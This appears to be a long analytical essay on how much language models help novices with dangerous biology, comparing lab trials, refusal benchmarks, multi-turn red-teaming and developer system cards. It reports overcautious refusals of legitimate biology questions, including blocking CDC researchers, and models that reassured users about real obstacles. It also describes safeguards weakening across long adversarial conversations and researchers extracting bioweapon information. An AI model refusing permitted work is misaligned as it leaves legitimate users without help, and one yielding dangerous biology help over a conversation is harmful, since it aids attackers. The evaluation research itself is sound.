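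Between the second week and the eighth, the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the tasks don't seem to have been harder for one group. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, by contrast, participants with models were more confident than the controls at every checkpoint, but those tasks were written, and people have more reason to doubt advice in a laboratory, where the cells may die.

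In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out that a trial like this measures both what the models can do and how well participants use them. Many people may be slow to learn to use models well, and other companies may need months to build software that makes a new model more useful. He thinks the trial could therefore underestimate what models can do for people outside it, though he also thinks current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores.

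### An error made at the computer

The DNA task looks at first like evidence that novices failed because they lacked practical skill. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right way to join them. This choice is purely computational, so one would expect a language model to be most useful here. Of the 60 people in the model group who got as far as requesting materials, 56 were recorded as requesting the right ones, and only 12 of those finished the task. If 56 people had the right plan and 44 of them failed, the difficulty must have been mostly in the laboratory.

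In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and reached a different conclusion. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so the researchers looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task (model group) | People | Share of the previous stage |
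|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces in the last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Finished the task | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed with a workable plan. Among people with workable plans, the success rate at the practical step could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

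Rodriguez and colleagues say "could be" because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right plan. They may have been less able or less careful, in which case fewer than 41% of them would have succeeded. But some of the 17 may have found the right plan too late to finish, and might have succeeded with a few more weeks.

The conversations suggest that many of the wrong plans came from the models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended unsuitable materials for this task. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. At least 14 people in the control group found a working plan without a model, since 14 finished the task.

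Benchmark scores had given little indication of this. Active Site chose the models partly for their scores on published tests, one of which covers this type of DNA work. But experts write the questions in such tests, and novices are more likely to write low-quality prompts. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the mid-2025 models performed much worse on such prompts than 2026 models do.

The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models in the trial gave less help than a current model could have (quoted in Turner, 2026, *November 2026 links*, a newsletter on biology and data science). They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

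This is a reasonable expectation, but novices would still have to recognize the right answers and follow them, which people in the British medical trial often failed to do. Better tolerance of badly worded questions should help novices more directly, though neither improvement would give them the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers have long disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters. Many regard tacit knowledge as the main thing that keeps untrained people from doing dangerous biology. If they are right, improving written advice can help only so much. Rodriguez and colleagues write that if the barrier is insurmountable, biosecurity should concentrate more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract laboratories or remotely operated ones.

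In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the tacit knowledge barrier is much weaker than people assume, and that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol reliably and recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years.

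They accept that the most difficult of these skills, which they call expert judgment, are a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest ways of causing harm with biology need only the basic ones. To show that many people already have basic skills, they cite the about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, the some 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year, and the amateurs who work in community laboratories. They also argue that instructions are easy to find and that many protocols can work despite mistakes.

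Jia and colleagues estimate that people can learn, within days, many of the other skills needed to produce a virus, and can practice them to competence within a few weeks (a part of the post highlighted in Turner 2026, *October 2026 links*). They add that competence doesn't require perfect technique, but say they aren't claiming anyone with basic skills could immediately make a weapon.

The cell culture results support them. Biologists traditionally learn this work from a mentor, partly because it depends on clean technique and on judging cells by eye. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded within eight weeks without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues think this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge makes such tasks hard for novices. The reanalysis of the DNA task also supports them, because it attributes many of the failures to computer work rather than laboratory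 work.

The number of graduates is weaker evidence. It shows that people can learn laboratory skills from teachers, who correct mistakes as they happen. Someone working in secret would have to learn without a teacher, and Jia and colleagues estimate that manual techniques take longer to learn that way.

The trial also gives good reason to think that tacit knowledge remains a serious barrier. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Even so, about 94% of participants didn't complete all three core tasks. In the DNA task, 17 of the 29 people with the right plan failed, and a better plan could not have helped them. Among people who had shown some practical skill by succeeding at cell culture, only about a quarter of those with models and a fifth of those without went on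 to produce the virus. Some of them may have chosen the wrong materials or run out of time, so we can't attribute all these failures to technique. But an attacker would also face problems that the trial removed.

The forecasts are another reason to be careful with experts' estimates of how fast beginners learn. Parry and colleagues report that the median virologist expected 30% of the control group to complete the core tasks and superforecasters expected 8%, while the actual figure was 6.6%. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but they knew the work best and were the most optimistic about novices. Skilled people often forget how hard something was to learn. Jia and colleagues base their argument on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so their estimate of a few weeks could be too optimistic for the same reason.

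Part of the disagreement is about which knowledge has to be tacit. Ouagrham-Gormley's example of the Soviet production site concerns experts who needed other experts beside them to adapt a complicated process, which is close to what Jia and colleagues call expert judgment. Jia and colleagues agree that this takes years, but disagree with her about whether an attacker would need it. A trial with harmless materials and supplied equipment can't settle that question. It can only provide evidence about basic skills, and the results there are mixed. Many beginners learned to keep cells alive in a few weeks, but few completed all the other tasks.

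How much a conversation can add also depends on why beginners fail. A model could help a beginner recognize common failures, but if the beginner lacks manual skill, it can do little more than recommend practice.

### Why weeks of advice added so little

The participants had most of what should make extended interactions with a model useful. They could describe a failure to a model, ask again, compare several models and repeat the experiment as often as time allowed. In the DNA task, they could also send their products for analysis and get results within a day. Yet 27 of the 60 people who had requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. Some of them may have tried only once, but as a group they had up to eight weeks of access and did not correct a mistake that could be found at a computer.

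In the ten-step example, d stood for how often a user notices a wrong answer. In a laboratory, it helps to separate noticing that something has failed from working out that the advice was the cause. Suppose a model tells the pupil to sow her beans at the wrong time of year, and none come up. She can see that they failed, but she also watered them irregularly and isn't sure she sowed them at the right depth, so she may blame her own mistakes rather than the advice. If she tells the model about the watering, it may help her water the next tray better, but that tray will also fail because she is still sowing at the wrong time.

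A novice following a plan that can't work has little reason to suspect it, whereas a trained biologist who had done the practical steps many times would suspect it sooner. Asking the model again may not help, because a model that has given a wrong answer once is likely to repeat it. More messages can then mean more time spent on the same plan.

The trial had no group limited to one answer per question, so it can't show how much the conversation itself added. It does show that hundreds of messages over eight weeks don't guarantee much help. Anyone who used the above-expert benchmark scores of mid-2025 models to predict what novices would achieve in a laboratory would have greatly overestimated the danger.

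Better advice could change this even if novices' practical skills stayed the same. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

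After the forecasters had learned the trial's results, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat in 2026 would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete all three core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis traced many of the failures to wrong plans.

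## Whether safeguards that hold for one message hold for a conversation

The models in the eight-week laboratory trial ran without their safety filters, but someone planning harm would usually be using a released model with safeguards. If those safeguards block a dangerous request in a single message but don't reliably block it over a conversation, a single-turn evaluation makes the model look safer than it is, even when testers have measured its knowledge perfectly.

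Zhang and colleagues' own citations support this part of the case against single questions. The two 2024 papers they cite, by Li et al. (not the paper that introduced WMDP) and by Gibbs et al., are evidence that refusals can weaken over several messages, not that a model knows more biology than its benchmark score indicates. Most participants in the trial mentioned no trouble with safeguards, but they had no harmful plan for a safeguard to detect.

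### One prompt, one answer

BioTIER (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is the SecureBio test on which Beam refused 65% of the requests it should have refused. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand and approved each one by consensus over three rounds. A narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe accounts for 249 of the prompts. Another 149 cover dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss but the general public should not. The other 144 are harmless, though some deliberately come close to the boundary by asking about a risky topic in general terms. The prompts vary in length, tone and apparent expertise, so a model can't score well just by reacting to alarming words.

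A model that refused everything would get full marks on the dangerous prompts, which is why the test needs harmless ones. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, puts both in one measure of selectivity:

S = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of matched harmless requests refused)

A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero, like one that refuses nothing. But selectivity can also hide frequent refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses 90% of dual-use requests and 40% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 50 points, the same as a model that refuses 50% of dual-use requests and no harmless ones. Mahato therefore reports refusals of legitimate questions separately. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of a set of legitimate biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. Such refusals can also do harm. According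 to Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Their refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The best model with public weights refused less than half, so Beam's 65% is high for a model that anyone can download. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless prompts, and the lowest score was 75%. Cautious models mostly made wrong refusals on prompts close to the boundary.

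These scores can change within days, because developers adjust their filters after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the dangerous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. In an earlier rerun, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%. Anyone who compares a single-turn score with a multi-turn score therefore has to check that both tests ran under the same safeguards, because a drop could just mean that the developer changed a filter between them.

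### How a conversation becomes a test

Multi-turn red-teaming needs someone to play the user. Experts know which answers would be useful and can tell whether they are right, but they are expensive and each runs a conversation differently. Novices are closer to the people many developers worry about, but their failures are harder to interpret. A novice who gets nothing dangerous out of a model may have been stopped by a strong safeguard or may not have known what to ask.

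A model can play the user in thousands of conversations at little cost, but it may not behave like a person. In the British medical trial, simulated patients did much better than real ones. A simulated attacker could likewise differ from a real one, by being more skilled or less persistent.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic's policy experts write a specification for each scenario, describing who the user is, what they want and how they try to get it. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages, and the tested model replies. In a new set of tests about covert influence campaigns, each of 16 scenarios produces ten different conversations. Repeating a scenario helps because a single conversation may go well or badly by chance, but ten conversations from one scenario are less informative than conversations from ten different scenarios.

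Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation. In the influence tests, partial help counts as harmful even if the model stops before completing the request. This rule catches small pieces of help that could add up, but it also treats a minor lapse like a serious one. For biology, it also matters whether the answer was correct, because a model that gives a dangerous-sounding but useless answer has failed to refuse but hasn't helped the user much.

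People can grade a few hundred transcripts, but larger tests usually rely on another model. A grading model can recognize a plain refusal fairly easily, but it has more trouble judging how much useful information remains in a partial answer. Mahato tested automated graders from three model families on this second task, in 7,200 judgments, and none met the standards set in advance. Low rates of "safe" replies should therefore count more as evidence of how often a model complies than of how much a user learns from it.

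A multi-turn test needs harmless conversations for the same reason that BioTIER needs harmless prompts. Without them, a model that began refusing every user after ten messages would look very safe, even though it would be useless to a student who had spent an hour asking about the immune system.

### Message, conversation and account

The same behavior can look safe or unsafe depending on whether testers evaluate messages, conversations or accounts. Testing single messages takes few resources, and scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same prompts. But a question that is harmless alone may be part of a dangerous project, and a model that refuses the first request may still answer the fifth.

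A test that scores whole conversations can detect both problems. Its scores depend on how long the conversations are, since a model that writes fifty replies has more chances to fail than one that writes five. The test also misses anything the user did in other conversations, even on the same day.

Over weeks, the account is the natural unit to assess, because a company can consider one customer's conversations together. It can also set different safeguards for different customers before they send a message. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, so a conversation that fails a test on Fable might be appropriate on Mythos.

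Accounts don't always correspond to individual people, though. The platform that Anthropic closed in May 2026 served dozens of scientists, and its operator returned within days. A company also can't see what its customers ask other companies' models, and someone who runs a downloaded model needs no account at all. This is one reason Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on limits. SecureBio estimates that models with public weights are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, so strict safeguards on the best models delay misuse only briefly if a permissive model of similar ability can soon be downloaded.

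AI agents also make it harder to count turns, because an agent may take many steps in response to a single message. Marshall and colleagues contrast BioTIER with BioSecBench-Refusal, a test that gives agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a biosecurity hazard, which the agent has to notice as it works.

### Twenty attempts

Suppose that a safeguard stops a harmful request with probability q and that a user makes k attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

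1 − qᵏ

If q is 0.95 and k is 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts will probably let through at least one of 20. To keep that chance down to 5%, it would have to stop each attempt 99.74% of the time. On a test of a few hundred prompts, that rate is hard to tell apart from 99%, which would give an 18% chance of letting through at least one of 20 attempts.

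Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure can be much lower or much higher than 64%. If the safeguard always stops 95% of requests and never stops the other 5%, the chance that a request gets through stays at 5% however often the user repeats it. But people also learn from refusals, and what they have already written stays in the conversation and can affect the next reply. If the probability of stopping an attempt starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point each time, the chance that at least one of the 20 attempts gets through is 96%. The safeguard would score 95% on a single-turn test in all three cases.

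A company can also reduce this risk by keeping track of refusals. Suppose each blocked request has a one-in-five chance of getting the user's account closed. With the original 95% safeguard, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through falls from 64% to about 21%, as long as the user can't return under another name.

A check that covers the whole conversation can do better than one that judges each message separately, because it gains evidence as the conversation grows. Let Lᵢ be how many times more likely message i is to come from someone planning harm than from an honest user. If each message provides new evidence, then

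odds of harm after n messages = odds at the start × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose one in 10,001 users of a service is planning harm, so the starting odds are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a user planning harm is twice as likely as an honest user to send each message in a conversation. After one message, the odds that the user is planning harm are 1 to 5,000, and a filter that blocked the message would stop 5,000 honest users for every dangerous one. After 20 messages, the odds are about 105 to 1 that the user is planning harm. The whole conversation then clearly justifies a block, even though no single message in it would.

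This sum also assumes independence, and it fails in the same way. An honest virologist may ask 20 questions about viruses. The first suggests an interest in viruses, and most of the others only confirm it, so a check that counted every question as new evidence would soon flag many honest virologists. A good conversation-level check has to weigh each message by what it adds to the earlier ones.

Honest users are also more likely to be wrongly refused at least once as they send more requests. Anthropic reports that, on its consumer site, Fable 5.1 wrongly refused 0.34% of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. If those errors were independent, someone who sent 100 such requests would have a 29% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

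### What happens over fifty replies

In the 64% calculation, the safeguard is equally strong on every attempt, so the risk grows only because there are more attempts. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested whether safeguards also get weaker during a conversation. The study used three models with public weights and two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same goal, and a separate model, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

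For short conversations, they had the model and the simulated user each write two alternatives at every turn, and followed every branch for six replies. This produced 2,048 conversations from one opening request, and they repeated the process ten times for each model and request. Longer conversations would have produced too many branches, so they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labeled safe.

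| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In these rows, the safeguards lost about half their strength within six replies and then weakened more slowly, so an ordinary multi-turn evaluation could cover most of the loss. The table also understates how many conversations include an unsafe reply, because the share with none can't be higher than the lowest figure in a row and is probably lower.

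Later in the long conversations, the share of safe replies kept falling even though Llama Guard labeled more of the simulated user's messages safe, so the user's latest message doesn't seem to explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis think the history of the conversation may be responsible, though they caution that a message can look safe and still serve a harmful goal. Their experiment also can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effects of the repeated requests and earlier replies in it.

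These percentages are not reliable estimates for biology or for the leading models. Salmani and Lewis tested only two requests, neither described as biological, on fairly small models running without a company's filters or account checks. One automated grader made every judgment, and the growing conversation could have influenced its labels as well as the models' replies. A reply labeled unsafe was not necessarily accurate. But every model became less safe over the conversation on both requests, and two of the three went from a perfect score on the weapon request to failing about half the time within six replies. I would be surprised if first-reply scores were a good guide to long conversations with other models of this kind.

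### What developers publish

The leading developers' own tests are less alarming, partly because their models are better protected. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without extra instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from requests about illegal drugs, not biology. On Anthropic's consumer site, which adds standing instructions to every conversation, Fable 5.1's rate was 99.53%.

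Without extra instructions, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons. The consumer site's instructions and the other safeguards that Anthropic applies to released models helped close the gap. Experts who read the transcripts found that the model still declined the most dangerous steps but sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

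Anthropic gives exact figures for child safety, and they show how much single-request and conversation scores can differ. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations. Part of the gap arises because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. But if each of ten replies had an independent 99.90% chance of being harmless, about 99% of conversations would still pass. The conversation scenarios may also be harder than the single requests, so length may not explain all of the rest. On the consumer site, the gap disappeared, with scores of 99.98% on single requests and 100% on conversations.

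Single-turn and multi-turn results don't always change in the same direction from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs, but better results in conversations about biological weapons. Someone who looked only at the overall single-turn score would have concluded that the safeguards had become slightly weaker. For Opus 5, Anthropic had reported high single-turn scores and multi-turn behavior similar to that of Opus 4.8.

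Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the filters and monitoring used on the released model, so the results probably understate how hard it is to get dangerous help in practice. They also understate how often honest users are refused. Without those filters or extra instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the acceptable requests. Opus 5.5, released with similar safeguards, answered only 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless prompts in late October. The models and prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests most of the refusals came from the filters. In August, Anthropic had already reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model.

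OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate sections on trust-based access, model behavior, and biological and chemical safeguards, alongside its tests of biological knowledge. Constantin reports that, in tests made public in July 2026, Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in short conversations.

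## Longer trials that developers run before release

In the system cards that accompany its models, Anthropic writes that it studies whether a model can help someone through long tasks with many steps, rather than whether a single prompt can produce a dangerous answer. Before releasing its most capable models, the company runs trials in which people work with the model for about two days to produce a written plan or protocol. Experts grade the plan or protocol, but nobody tests it in a laboratory.

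Two days is far longer than a benchmark question takes but much shorter than the seven weeks RAND gave its red teams with 2023 models. Anthropic's trials with people haven't become longer since 2025, but the company has changed the tasks, participants and grading. It has also added tests in which a model works alone for up to 24 hours.

### Two days to write a plan

In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet and averaged 25%. People who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high (about 63%), and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high (about 43%).

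The result for Opus 4 was half of Anthropic's fivefold threshold. Anthropic still applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections when it released the model, because the trial and its other tests couldn't rule out the level of help that those protections are meant for. This was reasonable, because a developer who waited for a clear result from groups this small could easily miss a real danger. With nine people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations.

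In a 2026 Anthropic trial, experts wrote detailed protocols for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. Graders counted the critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to stop a protocol from working. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4.6 had 6.6 critical failures on average, and those written with the newer Claude Mythos Preview had 4.3.

One critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, so the share of protocols with none matters more than the average. If failures occurred independently and at random, that share would be

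P(no critical failures) = e⁻ᵐ

where m is the average number of failures. This gives about 0.14% with Opus 4.6 and 1.4% with Mythos Preview. The newer model would have made a flawless protocol ten times as likely, though almost everyone would still have failed. In practice, the weakest participants probably made a large share of the mistakes. That would leave more flawless protocols than the formula predicts and a smaller ratio between the two models.

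In a second trial of Mythos Preview, people with doctorates in biology tried to develop a scenario for a catastrophic attack. None produced a plan without critical flaws, and neither did the model when it worked alone as an agent. In a separate exercise, specialists in the relevant fields used the same model and consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model mainly multiplies abilities people already have.

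The company measured the uplift from Mythos Preview against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. That baseline is sensible for measuring how much AI has helped in total, but it is less useful for estimating the effect of releasing one more model, because an attacker in 2026 could already use several others.

### Biologists paired with experts on models

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic used a defensive task in which teams had 16 hours over two days to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of six biologists with doctorates worked with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the kind of disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Anthropic designed the exercise to test whether a generalist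 with a model can match a leading specialist, which is close to the definition of the CB-2 threshold.

Independent graders rated two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic describes this as the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test of the model.

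Every team had the model, however, so the exercise couldn't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it, and the number of days saved is the graders' estimate. Six teams are also too few to establish that the specialists had no advantage left.

When Anthropic repeated the task with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which reports came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing technical problems, such as a tradeoff between several of the proposed changes that the model hadn't mentioned. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists on this task, if there was a large gap to begin with.

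*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. This time the trial had two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team with expertise in bacteriophages.

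If a working day has eight hours, the teams finished about seven and a half times as fast as the graders thought possible without the model. But the estimate for the older Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, almost five times as long as for Mythos 5.2. The tasks were different, so the estimate depends heavily on the task and the graders as well as on the model. It also measures only how fast people produced a report, and the low feasibility scores suggest that most of the plans in those reports would have failed.

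### What experts noticed in long sessions

Anthropic also asks specialists to develop an attack scenario with a model and then rate how much it helped. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview. Their median rating was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was also 2.

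Experts' ratings can differ a lot. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With only three chemists, it's hard to know whether the third had an unusual opinion, asked harder questions or used the model badly. The experts also rate the feasibility of scenarios they helped write, which may make them too generous.

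The experts' comments are more informative than the ratings because they describe problems that a single question can't reveal. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 lost track of constraints during long sessions and gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions. It often detected a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway, and it recovered poorly when people pointed out its errors. Mythos 5.1 started with optimistic plans and reassured users about real obstacles, but it readily revised those plans when challenged.

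Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In the terms of the ten-step example, d, the share of wrong answers that a user notices, was higher for experts than for non-experts using the same model. This observation is some of the most direct evidence on d in biology, though the company doesn't say how many errors each group caught.

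A group of Anthropic's own science fellows found that Mythos 5.1 helped them separate good ideas from bad ones, but that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. Reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible. A long conversation with the model therefore seems most useful to people who already know a good deal, as those who want more trials with trained scientists would expect.

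These sessions may understate what the released model can do. Participants used an earlier version without trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced there. It says this modestly reduces its confidence in the results.

### Help with writing and help with revising

In Amazon's much larger trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 139 of them for biology. They measured AI help with writing a plan separately from AI help with revising one the next day.

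Each plan's score was based on four to six expert ratings. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved for both writing and revising, each improvement was at least 10% of the scale, and both were statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. Only radiological plans met this rule. In biology, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert teacher's for 19% of the plans written with its help.

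The biology result is more informative than the results of the early RAND and OpenAI trials, which could reliably detect only larger differences. With 49 people writing plans with the model and 90 without it, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, or a somewhat larger difference after the correction.

The revision test was flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. People often improve a piece of writing when they return to it the next day, so some of any improvement would have come from the extra day. This makes the model look more helpful than it was, but the trial still found no material uplift in biology.

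Under the strict rule, by contrast, a model that helped people a great deal with writing a plan but not with revising one would count as giving no material uplift. An attacker would still benefit from the much better first plan. The two comparisons did diverge in at least one of the four fields, where they showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Because the changes included filters, the retest measures what a user can get from the model, which may be less than the model is capable of producing.

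Gupta and colleagues accept that a trial like theirs can only predict whether a plan would work, because nobody can be allowed to carry one out. Anthropic's trials have the same limit. A longer trial on paper gives people more time to improve a plan, but they never get the most useful feedback, which is a failed experiment.

### Agents that work for a day

Developers can run longer tests more cheaply without human participants. In Anthropic's two "long-form virology" tasks, an agent with software tools works through a complex project on paper and receives a score for the whole project. Anthropic considers a score above 80% notable. The programming tasks in ABC-Bench also test agents on extended work.

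An experiment with two Anthropic models shows what a longer test can add. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. Each had to design 30 proteins that attach to one protein in the body but not to another that is almost identical. The table compares the two models on this project and on some of the shorter tests.

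| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, original version | 56% | 59% |
| VCT, updated version | 59% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, first task | 77% | 80% |
| Long-form virology, second task | 91% | 87% |
| Protein designs delivered in 24 hours (goal: 30) | 30 | 17 in one run, 0 in another |

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. In one run, Opus 5 gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Checking can therefore hurt an agent's results more than it improves them.

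The shorter tests did not show this difference, and in this case they overstated how useful Opus 5 was for long projects. But there were only three runs in total, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model. Anthropic also did not report whether the delivered proteins worked.

Scores on the longer tests also depend on how testers grade them. Mythos 5 fell below 80% on the first virology task partly because it wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned points. In a DNA design test, Opus 5 met the criteria for seven of ten targets and Mythos 5 for only two, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable in biology. Anthropic increasingly doubts that this test indicates whether a design would work and plans to stop using it.

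Another of Anthropic's tests compares models with people. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics has given 57 skilled people a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and asked them to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The models get two hours of computer time, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers.

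This budget may be too small to show what a model can do, because a serious attacker could afford to spend far more. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens of output from its newest model cost $40, much less than a specialist would charge for an afternoon.

Anthropic also ran a longer version that gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, and most of the earlier models improved on all but one. These results support the view that a short test understates what a model can achieve with more time and feedback. But the longer version changed the time, token budget and information together, so it can't show which of them helped.

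A long test can also resemble a single question if the model can submit only one answer. In another task from Dyno, a model has 24 hours to predict which variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly, but it cannot revise its predictions after seeing the results.

### How results become a decision

Anthropic has to judge from all of this evidence whether a model crosses its CB-2 threshold, which changed during 2026. When the company tested Mythos Preview, a model crossed CB-2 if it could significantly help capable teams develop weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, many models already did so just by making people more productive. The company has since updated the threshold as part of changes to its safety policy, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A model now crosses CB-2 if it can replace one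 of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

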